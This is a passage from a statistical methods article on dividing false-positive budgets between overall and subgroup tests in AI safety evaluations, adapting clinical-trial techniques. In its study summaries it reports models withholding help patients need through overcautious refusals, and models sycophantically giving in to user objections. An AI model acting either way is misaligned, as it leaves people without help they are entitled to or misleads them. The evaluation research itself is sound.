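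The sequence gained 0.007 when the planners' assumptions were exactly right and lost 0.017 when the effects were uncertain. Spiers and colleagues point out that treating the effects as independent probably exaggerates the benefit of spreading the budget, since a drug that helps with one symptom often helps with others. The same is likely in AI evaluations, since a model that is unusually weak in one neglected language may be weak in several.

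The average is only as reliable as the prior used to compute it. An evaluator may want to base the prior on results from an earlier model or a pilot test. Whether this is legitimate depends on which of those data are also used in the final test.

### Putting a value on each finding

Expected power counts every successful evaluation equally, even if some findings are more useful. Spiers and colleagues use a gain function, which assigns a value to every possible set of rejected hypotheses. The planners choose the graph with the highest expected gain. Expected gain equals any-rejection power when every set with at least one rejection is worth 1, and it equals the power to reject everything when only the complete set is worth 1. Since the search considers only graphs that control the family-wise error rate, a bad gain function can waste power but can't raise the false-positive risk above the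 budget.

In the running example, suppose the first alarm is worth 1 because it stops the release, and a second adds 0.25 because it helps the developer locate the problem. Suppose also that after either test raises an alarm, its share of the false-positive budget is added to the other's. The expected gain is then 0.73 with starting shares of 4% for the overall test and 1% for the subgroup test, 0.75 with an even split, and 0.76 with 1% overall and 4% for the subgroup. The last figure is 0.66 + 0.25 × 0.41, where 0.66 is the chance of at least one alarm and 0.41 is the chance of two. Different values for the alarms could change this ranking.

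Spiers and colleagues' main subgroup example has a larger gain. They consider a drug tested in all patients and in a subgroup containing two-fifths of them. Each population has one main and two secondary outcomes, and the false-positive budget is 2.5%. A successful main test is worth 4 in all patients and 3 in the subgroup. Each successful secondary test adds a quarter of the main test's value in that population, but only if the main test there also succeeds. They divide the total by its maximum, 10.5, so that the gain lies between 0 and 1.

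| Procedure | Expected gain | Power for the main outcome, all patients | Power for the main outcome, subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised graph | 0.814 | 85.8% | 87.1% |
| Fixed sequence, highest planned power first | 0.778 | 76.3% | 90.0% |
| Holm | 0.770 | 79.6% | 81.9% |

The fixed sequence tests the subgroup's main outcome first, so that test has its full 90% power. The optimised graph has about 3 points less power for that test and almost 10 points more for the test in all patients. But the example uses the same assumed effects to choose the graph and to evaluate it, which favours the optimised graph.

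The advantage over Holm's procedure is much smaller in some of the other examples. In a trial with two doses and two outcomes, the aim is an 85% chance of success on both outcomes for at least one dose. The optimised graph needs 1,080 patients, Holm's procedure 1,086 and the best fixed sequence 1,200. In a trial for atopic dermatitis, where every procedure tests the two main outcomes first, the optimised graph's gain is 0.774 and Holm's is 0.770. Holm's procedure is therefore a good default when the planners can't agree on values, although it ignores any difference in importance.

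People have to supply the values. Spiers and colleagues suggest that clinical, commercial and regulatory experts rate each finding separately from 0 to 100, discuss large differences, and then rate them again. The experts should rate how valuable a finding would be, not how likely it is. Otherwise the calculation counts probability twice, once in the ratings and again in the statistical power.

An AI evaluator would need to decide, for example, whether a subgroup alarm still has value after an overall alarm. It does if the developer needs to know which language to fix, but it has little value if the developer will retrain the whole model either way. Spiers and colleagues handle the second situation by counting the subgroup finding only when the overall test hasn't succeeded.

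The answer also depends on whose values the calculation uses. Ondra and colleagues compared a company that sells a drug with a public health authority that wants patients to benefit. Both pay the costs of the trial. The company's reward depends on the effect measured in the trial, because Ondra and colleagues assume that buyers pay more for a drug with a larger measured effect. The authority's reward depends on the true effect, so a false positive can leave it with a net loss.

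When the drug had no effect, the best decision was to run no trial for the authority and the smallest trial allowed for the company. The company favored a small trial because its results are more variable, and a lucky result could still bring a large reward. Across the designs Ondra and colleagues considered, the authority consistently preferred larger trials than the company did.

Ondra and colleagues also optimised the significance levels. With a large market and weak evidence that the drug's benefit differed between groups, the subgroup received a higher level than the full population at almost every subgroup size, to make up for its smaller sample. With a small market and strong evidence of a difference, most of the budget went to the full population when the subgroup was small and to the subgroup when it was large. They concluded that simple rules of thumb are hardly feasible because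 the best division is sensitive to the prior, the costs and the size of the market.

A developer that profits from a safety certificate has an incentive like the drug company's. A 5% error budget still caps the risk of a false certificate, but the split that maximises the developer's expected profit may not give the most statistical power to the tests that matter most for protecting users. The evaluator should therefore publish the values used to optimise the split, so that others can see whose interests it serves.

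### How much overall power to give up

An evaluator may find it easier to set a minimum power for the overall test than to assign a value to every finding. *Optimal Tests of Treatment Effects for the Overall Population and Two Subpopulations* (Rosenblum, Liu and Yen, 2013) shows how to get the most subgroup power for a given minimum. The trial has two subgroups that together make up the whole population, and three null hypotheses, one for each subgroup and one for the whole population.

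Instead of dividing the budget into shares, they divide the possible test results into regions:

1. They plot the two subgroups' z-scores on a square grid from −5 to 5 and cut it into small squares with sides of 0.02.
2. For each square, they define unknown probabilities of rejecting each possible set of null hypotheses.
3. They require the family-wise error rate to stay within 5% on a fine grid of cases where at least one null hypothesis is true, and the overall test to have the chosen minimum power.
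4. A computer finds the probabilities that give the most power in the subgroups, averaged over a prior.

Rosenblum and colleagues allow probabilities instead of only yes-or-no decisions. This makes every condition a simple sum, so they can use linear programming, a standard method for large problems of this kind. Their problem has about 1.5 million unknowns and 1.8 million conditions, but it is practical to solve because it is sparse, meaning that most conditions involve only a few of the unknowns. They calculate that no other valid procedure could improve on theirs by more than 0.005 in their average measure of subgroup power.

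In the case with two equal subgroups, the sample is large enough to give the overall test 90% power when it gets the whole budget. If the planners keep all 90%, the procedure has 39% power to detect a benefit that exists in only one subgroup. If they accept 88% overall, the subgroup power rises to 51%. Giving up 2 points of overall power therefore adds 11 or 12 points in whichever subgroup benefits. Lowering overall power below about 84% brings almost no further gain.

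When one subgroup makes up 63% of patients and the prior favours a benefit there, the same 2-point loss of overall power raises power in that subgroup from 55% to 67%, and in the smaller one from 25% to 30%. Planners who won't accept any loss can enrol more patients instead. In the equal case, a 6% larger trial keeps overall power at 90% and raises the power to detect a benefit confined to one subgroup from 42% to 52%.

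The running example offers a similarly favorable trade-off even with fixed shares. Moving half a percentage point of the 5% budget from the overall test to the subgroup test lowers the overall test's power from 56% to 54% and raises the subgroup test's power from zero to 28%. The first small share adds the most power because even a very strict test can detect a large breach.

Rosenblum and colleagues also show that an optimiser needs the full error constraint, because it can gain power by allowing more false positives in any case the constraint leaves out. They repeated the calculation while controlling false positives only when the treatment had no effect in either subgroup. The resulting procedure had a 54% risk of a false positive when the treatment worked in just one of two equal subgroups.

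### Limiting the largest loss

Some evaluators may have no prior they trust. Li and Dong (2026), in *Minimax regret and monotone optimality in multiple testing*, compare each procedure with the test an evaluator would run if they knew which claim to pursue. That test uses the full budget on that claim. Regret is the power lost by not knowing which claim to pursue, and the minimax procedure minimizes the largest possible regret.

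With fixed shares, the calculation for the running example is a subtraction. The overall test has 56% power at the full 5%, and the subgroup test has 64%.

| Shares (overall, subgroup) | Power lost if the overall claim matters | Power lost if the subgroup claim matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, 1% | 4 points | 27 points |
| 2.5%, 2.5% | 12.5 points | 12.3 points |
| 1%, 4% | 26 points | 4 points |

The even split is almost exactly the minimax choice here because its two losses are nearly equal. Moving budget either way would increase the larger loss. Letting a test that rejects pass its share to the other reduces both losses when both claims are true, but this helps less when the other test is unlikely to reject.

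Li and Dong allow the effects to vary over a range. They prove that the worst cases always reduce to two, one in which the subgroup claim matters and one in which the overall claim does. In each, the effect on the rest of the evidence is as unfavourable as the range allows. The loss of power can be greatest, however, when the effect being tested is intermediate rather than the smallest in the range, because a very small effect is hard to detect even with the full budget and a very large one is easy to detect with a reduced share.

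The medical example uses published results for dupilumab, an asthma drug, with a false-positive budget of 2.5%. About 42% of patients belong to a subgroup with high counts of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. In the worst cases for one set of planning assumptions, the best procedure tested has 78.9% power for the subgroup claim, compared with 85.1% if that were known to be the claim that mattered. For the full population, the figures are 75.2% and 81.4%, so the loss is 6.2 points for each claim.

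That procedure gives each test a critical value that accounts for the overlap between the groups, and once either test rejects, it runs the other at the full level. With equal critical values, the largest loss is 6.76 points, and choosing the two values separately reduces it to 6.19. Li and Dong estimate that every procedure in the wide class they study has a largest loss of at least 6.18 points, so a more complicated rule in that class would gain at most about 0.01 points.

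Minimax regret needs no prior, but it still depends on the range of effects the evaluator considers plausible. It also treats a lost point of power as equally bad for either claim. That is hard to defend if a missed overall breach would affect millions of users and a missed subgroup breach only a few thousand, or if the harm in the subgroup would be much more severe. An evaluator with clear views about those consequences should use a gain function instead.

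### Moving test cases instead of budget

All these methods assume a fixed sample, but an AI evaluator can usually choose how many prompts to send from each group. That choice often affects the chance of a true finding much more than the division of the budget does.

In the running example, raising the subgroup from 400 to 1,000 of the 2,000 prompts cuts the standard error of its rate by 37%, from 1.5 to 0.95 percentage points. The standard error of the overall rate, reweighted by each group's share of use, rises by 17%, from 0.67 to 0.78 points.

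| Subgroup prompts | Shares (overall, subgroup) | Overall power | Subgroup power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.5%, 2.5% | 43% | 52% |
| 400 | 4%, 1% | 52% | 37% |
| 700 | 2.5%, 2.5% | 40% | 75% |
| 700 | 4%, 1% | 48% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 2.5%, 2.5% | 34% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 4%, 1% | 41% | 80% |

With 700 subgroup prompts, a 4% share for the overall test and a 1% share for the subgroup test, both tests have more power than in the original plan with an even split. The extra prompts more than offset the subgroup test's smaller share, and the overall test's larger share more than offsets its less precise estimate. Changing the fixed shares alone could not improve both tests, because raising one share lowers the other.

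Moving the first few hundred prompts into the subgroup makes the overall test only slightly less precise. When every prompt's result is equally variable, sampling each group in proportion to its use gives the most precise overall rate, and small departures from those proportions barely reduce that precision. Moving 300 prompts into the subgroup cuts its standard error by 24% and raises the overall standard error by only 5%. Moving another 300 raises the overall standard error by a further 11%.

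If prompts are cheap, the evaluator can add more for the subgroup instead of reallocating existing ones. Adding 600 subgroup prompts to the original 2,000 gives 48% overall power and 89% subgroup power when the false-positive budget is split evenly. Prompts in a rare language may cost more than expected, because someone has to write them and a fluent speaker may have to check the scores. Oversampling also becomes harder with many subgroups. Six languages can't each receive half of a fixed set of prompts, so the evaluator again has to decide which findings matter most.

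## May pilot data decide the division?

The best split depends on the true rates, which the evaluator doesn't know before testing. A pilot can estimate them, and the evaluator may use that estimate to choose the split as long as the pilot data are independent of the final test data. A wrong estimate then reduces power but can't push the false-positive risk above the budget. If the evaluator instead chooses the split after looking at the final results, the risk can almost double.

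### Why an independent pilot is safe

After a pilot, an evaluator can study the results in any way at all before setting shares that add up to 5%. The proof that the final tests stay within the budget takes two steps:

1. Consider one possible pilot result and the shares it leads to. The final data are independent of the pilot, so these shares work exactly like shares fixed in advance, and the chance of at least one false positive is at most 5%.
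2. The same holds for every other pilot result, so the overall chance, which is an average over all of them, is also at most 5%.

Wasserman and Roeder (2006), in *Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, rely on this independence when they estimate the shares for a weighted Bonferroni correction from one part of the data and test on the other. The argument also covers Holm's procedure, fixed sequences and graphical procedures, because any rule that controls the error rate with a plan fixed in advance still controls it when evaluators choose the plan using independent data. They may therefore use a pilot to choose the starting shares, the order of the tests, or where each share goes after a rejection.

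The proof does not depend on the quality of the pilot. Even if the pilot is tiny or uses the wrong mix of prompts, the final tests will still have at most a 5% risk of a false positive. In the running example, a misleading pilot could at worst lead evaluators to put the whole budget on the overall test. The chance of at least one correct alarm would then be 56%, compared with 65% for an even split.

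### What happens when the test data choose the split

Imagine that an evaluator tests two languages with no prompts in common, and that the model is exactly at the limit in both. The evaluator looks at both results and gives the whole 5% to the language with the smaller p-value. A false alarm sounds if either p-value is 5% or less, which happens with probability

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

The evaluator nominally ran one test at 5%, but in effect ran both at 5% and reported the more alarming one. Doing the same with six languages gives a 26% false-positive risk, the same as with no correction for multiple tests. In the running example, the overall and subgroup tests overlap, but this lowers the risk only to about 8.9%.

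Choosing a language from only part of the data reduces the problem less than one might expect. In the next table, the evaluator picks the language with the worse results in that part, then tests all of that language's data at the 5% level.

| Share of the test data seen before choosing | Risk of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 10% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 8.8% |
| All | 9.75% |

Looking at a tenth of the data before dividing the budget adds almost 2 points because the early results are used twice. The evaluator gives more of the budget to a language because of them, and then they make that language's test more likely to reject. To correct for this, the evaluator can leave the early results out of the final test, or keep them in and test at a stricter level.

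### Which results count as a pilot in an AI evaluation?

An evaluator can safely use pilot data to choose the division if the pilot prompts come from the same population as the test prompts but aren't reused in the test. For example, if the evaluator draws 2,500 prompts at random and sets 500 aside for the pilot, the results on those 500 give no information about chance variation in the results on the other 2,000.

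The evaluator can also safely use results from an earlier version of the model to choose the division, provided that they come from different prompts. These results are useful because the two versions may share most of their weaknesses. This similarity doesn't break the independence condition, which concerns chance variation in the samples and not the true rates. But if the evaluator reuses the earlier version's prompts in the final test, an unlucky draw of difficult prompts in one language will make both versions look bad in that language.

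The same problem arises when the evaluator sends the same prompts to the same model twice and treats the first run as a pilot. The two runs are independent if the claim concerns only those prompts, because then only the model's responses vary by chance, and the second run draws new ones. But a safety limit normally concerns prompts in general, so the choice of prompts is also a source of chance variation, and both runs share it.

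The increase in false-alarm risk depends on how much prompts differ in their chance of producing a harmful response. If the model always gives a harmful response to some prompts and never to others, the second run gives the same results as the first, and the risk in the two-language example is again 9.75%. If differences between prompts account for half the variance in the scores, the risk is about 7.8%. It falls to 5% only if every prompt is equally likely to produce a harmful response, which is hardly realistic.

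An evaluator therefore needs a record of which prompts each stage used. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, shows why the word "pilot" is not enough. The study tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into several calls. It analysed 60,112 responses and had two kinds of preliminary work:

- An engineering pilot used about 130 cases per configuration to check that the software worked. Gringras discarded the results before the analysis, and they shaped none of the hypotheses.
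- Exploratory probes, with 50 cases per condition, shaped the hypotheses of a second experiment, which Gringras registered separately in advance.

The engineering pilot doesn't affect the error budget because it wasn't used to decide anything. The probes were used to decide something, and Gringras acknowledges that they make the second experiment less of a genuine prediction. This alone wouldn't raise the false-positive risk, by the independence condition, if the second experiment used new questions.

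The protocol called for new questions, but all 600 that Gringras used also appear in the main dataset. Gringras set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their responses, to zero wherever possible, so repeating a question would add little new variation. The study reports the second experiment only descriptively, without the planned significance tests. Reusing the questions therefore didn't produce a false claim of significance, but it would have been a serious flaw in an evaluation that issued certificates.

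The study also shows how a valid pilot can mislead an evaluator. Switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on four of five benchmarks, although the two formats also used different scoring methods. On sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, GPT-5.2 scored best in one format and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. One scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score for resisting sycophancy by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on the same questions. An evaluator who runs a multiple-choice pilot before an open-ended test may therefore assign most of the false-positive budget to the wrong subgroup.

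### How much power a wrong guess costs

When there are many tests, giving one of them a larger share of the false-positive budget reduces the others' power only slightly. Suppose an evaluator screens for fifty kinds of attack with a 5% budget, and each test has 50% power at its equal share of 0.1%. If the evaluator instead gives one attack ten times the share of any other, that attack gets 0.85% and the rest get 0.085% each. Power rises to 76% for the favoured attack and falls to 48% for each of the others. Guessing correctly which attack matters therefore adds 26 percentage points of power to detect it, compared with a loss of 2 points if the guess is wrong.

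Wasserman and Roeder prove that this asymmetry is general when only a small fraction of tests get extra weight. They also give an example in which the planner makes many mistakes. Of 1,000 tests, ten have real effects of equal size, and the planner wrongly expects weaker effects in another 100. Because the planner has still narrowed 1,000 candidates to 110, the resulting weights do at least as well as equal shares even in the worst case, unless the real effects are so large that both methods would almost certainly find them.

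The example behind this reassurance assumes that the planner's list includes every real effect. Also, if a pilot wrongly clears a language and the evaluator gives it no share of the budget, no breach in that language can set off the alarm. Giving every test a minimum share guards against this with little loss of power elsewhere, because the first small share of the budget adds the most power to a test.

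The other limit is the number of tests. With only two, any extra share of the false-positive budget for one comes entirely from the other, and the loss can be larger than the gain.

Robertson and Jaki examined using the results of one clinical trial to set the weights for a second. The first trial splits a 5% budget equally among all treatments. The second divides its own 5% among the treatments that passed the first, using their estimated effects to maximise the chance of at least one correct rejection. If no treatment passed, the second trial uses equal shares. They define success as the same effective treatment passing both trials.

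In simulations, the learned weights raised the chance of at least one success by up to 7.5 percentage points with two treatments, about 10 with three and 16 with five. For example, when three of five treatments worked, each with a true effect of 2.5 standard errors, the chance rose from about 70% to 80%.

Part of this gain comes from the definition of success. A treatment that fails in the first trial can't succeed overall, so any budget it gets in the second trial is wasted. An AI evaluator who learns shares from an earlier model version can't apply this rule, because a language that raised no alarm in the old version may still breach the limit in the new one. The gains for AI evaluations are therefore likely to be smaller. In the real eye-drop trials that Robertson and Jaki reanalysed, the learned weights changed none of the decisions.

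The weights also vary a lot by chance. In simulations where two treatments had the same true effect of 2 standard errors, the best split was even. The learned split was even on average, but in individual simulations one treatment often got the whole budget.

The method still performed well when the effects in the second trial were much larger or smaller than in the first, as long as the same treatment remained the better one. Robertson and Jaki found a loss only when they reversed the ranking, which lowered the chance of success by up to 6.3 points. They consider such a large reversal unrealistic for many trials. It seems more plausible in AI development, where a developer who learns that a model is weak in one language may fix that weakness before the next version. A division based on the old results would then assign budget to a problem that no longer exists.

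### Letting a pilot set the order of the tests

Developers of AI systems already use separate data to plan their tests. Farzaneh and Simeone cover a method called Pareto Testing, for choosing among many settings of a system that has to meet several limits at once. It divides the available data into two parts:

1. On the first part, the developer estimates how every candidate setting performs on every objective. They drop any setting that another one matches or beats on all objectives, and put the rest in order, starting with the one that seems most likely to meet the limits.
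2. On the second part, the developer tests the settings in that order as a fixed sequence.

This is valid because the order comes from data that the tests don't use. StepCOPS and BalanceRAG likewise use separate data to propose a plan and to test it. Farzaneh and Simeone apply Pareto Testing to scheduling in wireless networks, and a graph-based version to choosing prompts for a language model.

An evaluator could order subgroups in the same way. With six languages to certify, it would first test the one that looked safest in the pilot. But ordering helps only if the languages differ. If all six are equally safe and each independent test has 90% power at the 5% level, a fixed sequence and an equal split of the budget both produce 4.2 certificates on average.

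Now suppose that four languages are that safe and the other two are exactly at the limit. If the pilot puts the four safe languages first, the sequence gives them 3.1 certificates on average, compared with 2.8 for the equal split. If it puts one of the other two first, the sequence usually stops at once, and the safe languages get only about 0.15 certificates on average. With a small pilot, learning the order is therefore riskier than learning the shares. Holm's procedure avoids this risk because it orders the tests by their p-values.

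### Whether a pilot is worth its prompts

A new pilot is valid, but it may be a poor use of prompts. The evaluator in the earlier example can't tell whether the model's rate is 11.2% on all prompts, or 14% in the subgroup and 10% elsewhere. With 2,000 prompts, splitting the false-positive budget evenly gives an expected power of 62%, compared with about 70% for an evaluator who knows which is true.

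Suppose the evaluator can run a pilot of 500 more prompts, 100 of them in the subgroup, to judge whether the subgroup's rate is about the same as the rate on the other prompts or about 4 points higher. The estimated difference would have a standard error of more than 3.5 points, so the evaluator would pick the right possibility only about 70% of the time.

| Use of the 500 extra prompts | Expected power |
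|---|---|
| Not used, even split | 62% |
| Pilot, then the whole budget on the test it favours | 58% |
| Pilot, then 4% on the test it favours and 1% on the other | 63% |
| Added to the final test, even split | 70% |

Basing the division entirely on the pilot results is worse than having no pilot. Adjusting it only partly toward those results gains about a point. Adding the pilot's prompts to the final test instead gains 8 points, as much as knowing the right division in advance. If pilot results already exist, for instance from an earlier model version, using them takes no prompts away from the final test. A partial adjustment still makes sense then, since old results can be as uncertain as a small pilot.

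Pilots are more useful when they can rule out many tests. In *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies*, Yin and Small (2026) consider health studies with many possible outcomes, in which researchers use a planning sample to select outcomes and then test them on the remaining data. Yin and Small find the best sample sizes by simulation, adding artificial effects to real control data.

Power is usually flat near its maximum, so they accept any division that achieves at least 95% of the best power. Their advice for controlling the family-wise error rate is hard to apply because in the text they put about 60% of the data in the planning sample, but their algorithm optimises the share left for the final tests. A simulation of the evaluation at hand is a better guide than either reading.

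### Using the test data and paying for it

Shentu and colleagues studied a way to learn the split from the main evaluation without throwing any results away. They use a fraction t of the results, called internal data, to choose the split, and then test all the results at a stricter level. The procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the overall and subgroup z-scores from the fraction t.
2. Combine them with any earlier evidence to get a probability distribution for the true effects.
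3. For each possible split, calculate the chance that at least one final test will reject, given the results so far, and choose the split with the highest chance.
4. Test all the data with that split. The shares must satisfy the condition for overlapping tests, but with a penalised level αₜ in place of the full budget α.

The penalty is necessary because the early results remain in the final z-score:

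z(final) = √t × z(first part) + √(1 − t) × z(rest)

With t = 0.2, an early z-score of 2 contributes 0.89 to the final z-score. To find αₜ, a computer calculates the whole procedure's false-positive rate when neither effect exists, and lowers the level until that rate equals α. As with fixed shares, the false-positive risk is lower if only one null hypothesis is true.

The penalty grows with t. Strong earlier evidence reduces it by making the split less sensitive to the early results. With no earlier evidence, the split depends entirely on the test data, so the penalty is largest.

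The procedure even allows t = 1, where all the data are used both to choose the split and to run the tests. For a 2.5% budget, the penalised level is then 1.5%. Shentu and colleagues concede that this may seem controversial. Once all the results are in, the procedure can give the whole 1.5% to whichever test will reject at that level, so it rejects whenever either p-value is 1.5% or less. An even split that allows for the overlap gives the same rule when half the data are in the subgroup, because each test can then run at about 1.5%.

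Shentu and colleagues simulated a cancer trial with a 2.5% budget in which earlier evidence was misleading. In the first case, the drug reduced the rate of events such as deaths by about 30% overall and 45% in a subgroup that supplied 30% of the information. The earlier evidence had suggested reductions of 20% overall and 50% in a subgroup that supplied half the information. A split based on that evidence alone gave 0.2% to the overall test and 2.39% to the subgroup test.

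In the second case, the true reductions were about 20% overall and 55% in a subgroup with a fifth of the information. The earlier evidence had suggested reductions of 35% and 40%, again with half the information in the subgroup, and led to a split of 1.8% and 0.9%.

The table gives the chance of at least one correct rejection. We added the even split and calculated it with the any-rejection formula, which also reproduces the two figures for the fixed split.

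| How the split is chosen | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from the misleading evidence | 88% | 83% |
| Adaptive, using 10% or 20% of the trial's data | About 90% | About 86% |
| Even, using no evidence | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The adaptive split recovers 2 or 3 points lost to the misleading evidence. But an even split does about as well in both cases and needs no penalty or optimisation. These simulations therefore provide good evidence against trusting a doubtful prior, but much weaker evidence for using an adaptive split.

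Shentu and colleagues also compared the adaptive split, using no earlier evidence, with two fixed sequences, one starting with the overall test and the other with the subgroup test. The adaptive split was not the best in any of their three scenarios, but it stayed reasonably close to the best. Starting with the subgroup test did badly when the subgroup was small or benefited no more than other patients. The fraction t made little difference to the adaptive split's power. They conclude that reliable earlier evidence is enough on its own, and that internal data help mainly when that evidence is weak or possibly biased.

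The simpler alternative, leaving the early results out of the final tests, lost power quickly as the early portion grew. In the running example, setting aside 400 of the 2,000 prompts to choose the split lowers the chance of at least one correct alarm from 65% to about 57%, even if those prompts reveal the best split exactly. Setting aside 1,000 lowers it to about 42%. A better split can add only about one percentage point here, which doesn't make up for the missing prompts.

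Wasserman and Roeder also keep the early results in the final tests, but with a stricter guarantee. After seeing the first part of the data, they calculate each test's chance of ending in a false positive and set the critical values so that these chances add up to no more than the budget. The guarantee therefore holds whatever the first part shows, whereas Shentu and colleagues' guarantee holds only on average. In simulations with 1,000 tests and 50 real effects, Wasserman and Roeder's method found more of the effects than one that chose weights from half the data and ran the tests on only the other half.

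An AI evaluator could use either method easily. The evaluator can collect all 2,000 responses and have a computer draw a random 10% to guide the split, since those results don't have to be the first to arrive. But the penalty is correct only for the exact rule that the computer simulated, so the evaluator has to fix the earlier evidence, the method of choosing the split, and t before seeing any results. Someone who glances at the first 200 responses and adjusts the shares by eye can't calculate the right penalty.

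## What happens when the hypotheses were not fixed in advance?

An error budget only works if the evaluator would have run the same tests whatever the results had been. But an evaluator may decide which tests share the budget after seeing the results, change the planned analysis, find a subgroup by searching the data, or repeat the evaluation until the model passes. All four create more opportunities for a false positive than the final report shows, but they need different remedies.

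### Deciding afterwards which tests share the budget

Suppose a model is exactly at the limit in six languages with no prompts in common. An evaluator tests all six, then decides that only three mattered, including the one with the worst result. Splitting the 5% false-positive budget across three tests gives each 1.67%. But the worst result was selected from six, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.0167)^6, or about 9.6%.

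A sycophancy study shows how much a result can depend on the grouping. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) audits SycEval, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives in after an objection to its answer. Such benchmarks usually tell the model what format to answer in. On the same 36 questions, moving that instruction from the objection to the original question made one model, Qwen2.5-3B, give in 19 percentage points more often and another, Qwen3-4B, 7.8 points less often. The difference between the two models has a p-value of 0.0059.

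Gupta and colleagues applied Holm's procedure to this result in three different families of tests:

| Tests that share the 5% | Number of tests | Level for this result | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main hypotheses | 6 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| All comparisons in the experiment on instruction position | 13 | 0.0042 | No |
| All the comparisons in the main list | 41 | 0.0021 | No |

A p-value of 0.0059 is low enough for Holm's procedure if at most eight hypotheses remain to be tested, including this one. Three remain in the smallest family, 12 in the middle one and 24 in the largest.

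Gupta and colleagues prefer the family of six. They argue that the largest family penalises a hypothesis for being replicated and gives minor checks the same weight as the main claims. Their argument is reasonable, but they don't mention choosing this family before seeing the results.

Gupta and colleagues also write that the grouping changes the verdict on only one result, but their tables show a second. SycEval had reported that models give in more often when the objection comes before the model's answer. Gupta and colleagues found the opposite in three of five comparisons when the objections in both conditions named an answer. The second result is one of those three, the comparison for Qwen2.5-3B. Its p-value of 0.0162 is significant in the family of six, where the significance level is 0.025, but not in the family of 41, where the level is 0.0023.

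In a safety evaluation, the evaluator can choose the family of tests based on the decision that depends on them, since no statistical rule determines which family is right. Replications and minor checks can stay outside the family if the evaluator excludes them in advance and doesn't later use them to change the verdict. If the evaluator publishes every p-value, readers can apply a different grouping.

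### Changing the planned analysis

An evaluator can keep the registered hypotheses and still change how to test them. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on 60 medical scenarios, most written so that safety training might lead a model to withhold something the patient needs. Omission harm was scored from 0, for a response that gives the user a workable way forward, to 4, for a complete refusal to engage. One registered hypothesis was that each model's median omission harm is above 0.5. The six tests of this hypothesis, one per model, are alarm tests, so rejecting the null hypothesis counts against the model.

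Gringras's analysis differed from the registered plan in three important ways:

- The plan was to average the scores for each scenario. Gringras tested the scores of individual responses.
- The plan was to leave out empty responses. Gringras gave them the worst score, 4.
- The plan was to leave out pilot data. Of the 785 scores in the analysis, 540 came from a pilot.

In this analysis, all six tests raised an alarm, and the largest p-value was 0.00003, for GPT-5.2. When Gringras went back to scenario averages and left out the empty responses, GPT-5.2's p-value rose to 0.08, so only five alarms remained. Gringras reports both versions.

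GPT-5.2's 18 blank responses account for about half of its total omission harm. Its average score is 1.13 with them and 0.64 without them. Evaluators could reasonably count them, because a patient who gets a blank response gets no help, or exclude them, because 85 of GPT-5.2's 86 blank responses in the main run had used up the limit on output length and so may be a product of the test settings. Registration requires evaluators to settle such questions before they know which answer would flag a safety problem.

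The problem with the pilot scores is harder to fix. Gringras registered the hypotheses before the main run, but if the pilot results helped shape those hypotheses, including the results in the tests counts them twice. Excluding the pilot would leave only 245 scores.

Another departure from the plan made no difference to the verdicts. Gringras planned to test separately for each model whether it withholds more from patients than from doctors, but added an overall test of five models together, which gave a p-value of 0.003. Three of the five separate tests were significant under Holm's procedure. If the overall test had shared their false-positive budget, it would also have been significant, and the verdicts on the separate tests would have stayed the same.

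Registering a measure also doesn't make it accurate. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models, produced the omission scores. On 767 responses, its scores averaged 1.06, while those from a second judge model, which used a different scoring rule, averaged 0.15, below the 0.5 threshold. Gringras had planned to check Claude's scores against physicians' scores but didn't. Only seven responses have scores from both Claude and physicians. On those, Claude averaged 1.43, and the two physicians averaged 0.14 and 0.

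Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Exploratory As-Analyzed No-Detection of Culturally-Marked Predicate-Triggered PII Amplification*, asked whether a system that answers questions by looking up documents leaks more personal details when a question describes the person in culturally stereotyped terms. They registered one test for each of four cultures, each at the 1.25% significance level. They had planned to measure how often personal details got past a guardrail model, but they never ran that measure and instead counted leaks before any guardrail.

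One of the four tests was significant, but in the opposite direction to the prediction. For people with Latin American Spanish names, stereotyped questions produced 10 percentage points fewer leaks than the control questions (p = 0.006). The researchers then noticed that their measure counted a person's name as a leak, although the name was already in the question. The model had repeated the name in 17 of the 20 responses they checked. When they excluded names from the count, the difference was 8.75 points (p = 0.039), and none of the four tests was significant at the 1.25% level.

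Dropping a broken measure is good science, but nobody can know whether the researchers would have examined a result that matched their prediction as closely. Li and colleagues therefore describe all their tests as exploratory. They also warn that their samples were too small to reliably detect differences below about 11 to 13 points, so finding no difference is weak evidence that stereotyped questions are harmless.

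The same problem could favour a developer in a safety evaluation. If the developer re-examines its scoring only after an alarm, it will remove false alarms but leave scoring errors that make the model look safe.

Even one small choice raises the risk of a false positive. Suppose an evaluator can score the same responses in two ways, and the resulting z-scores have a correlation of 0.9. Reporting whichever one rejects the null hypothesis raises the risk from 5% to about 6.8%, and several such choices raise it further.

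If a plan has to change, the evaluator can require both the registered analysis and the new one to reject. The false-positive risk is then no higher than for the registered analysis alone, however the evaluator chose the new one. If nobody can run the registered analysis, the evaluator needs a new plan and fresh data.

### Finding the subgroup in the data

An evaluator who searches for a model's weakest subgroup will find one even if the model is equally safe in all of them. Suppose the 2,000 prompts in the running example cover 20 topics, with 100 prompts each, and the true rate of harmful responses is 10% in every topic. The worst topic would have a measured rate of about 16% on average. If each topic's test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

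Holm's procedure can handle 20 topics if the evaluator lists them beforehand. But a search through combinations of language, topic and phrasing has no such list, and an algorithm may evaluate thousands of subgroups before it reports one.

The simplest solution is to find the subgroup in one part of the data and test it in another. Freidlin and Simon proposed this for cancer trials in 2005, in *Adaptive Signature Design*. Their method is for drugs that may help only some patients, when nobody yet knows how to recognise them. With a 5% budget, it can work as follows:

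1. Test the drug in all patients at 4%. If this test rejects, the trial has succeeded.
2. Otherwise, use one part of the patients to build a rule that predicts from gene activity who will benefit.
3. Apply the rule to the remaining patients, and test the drug at 1% in those whom it selects.

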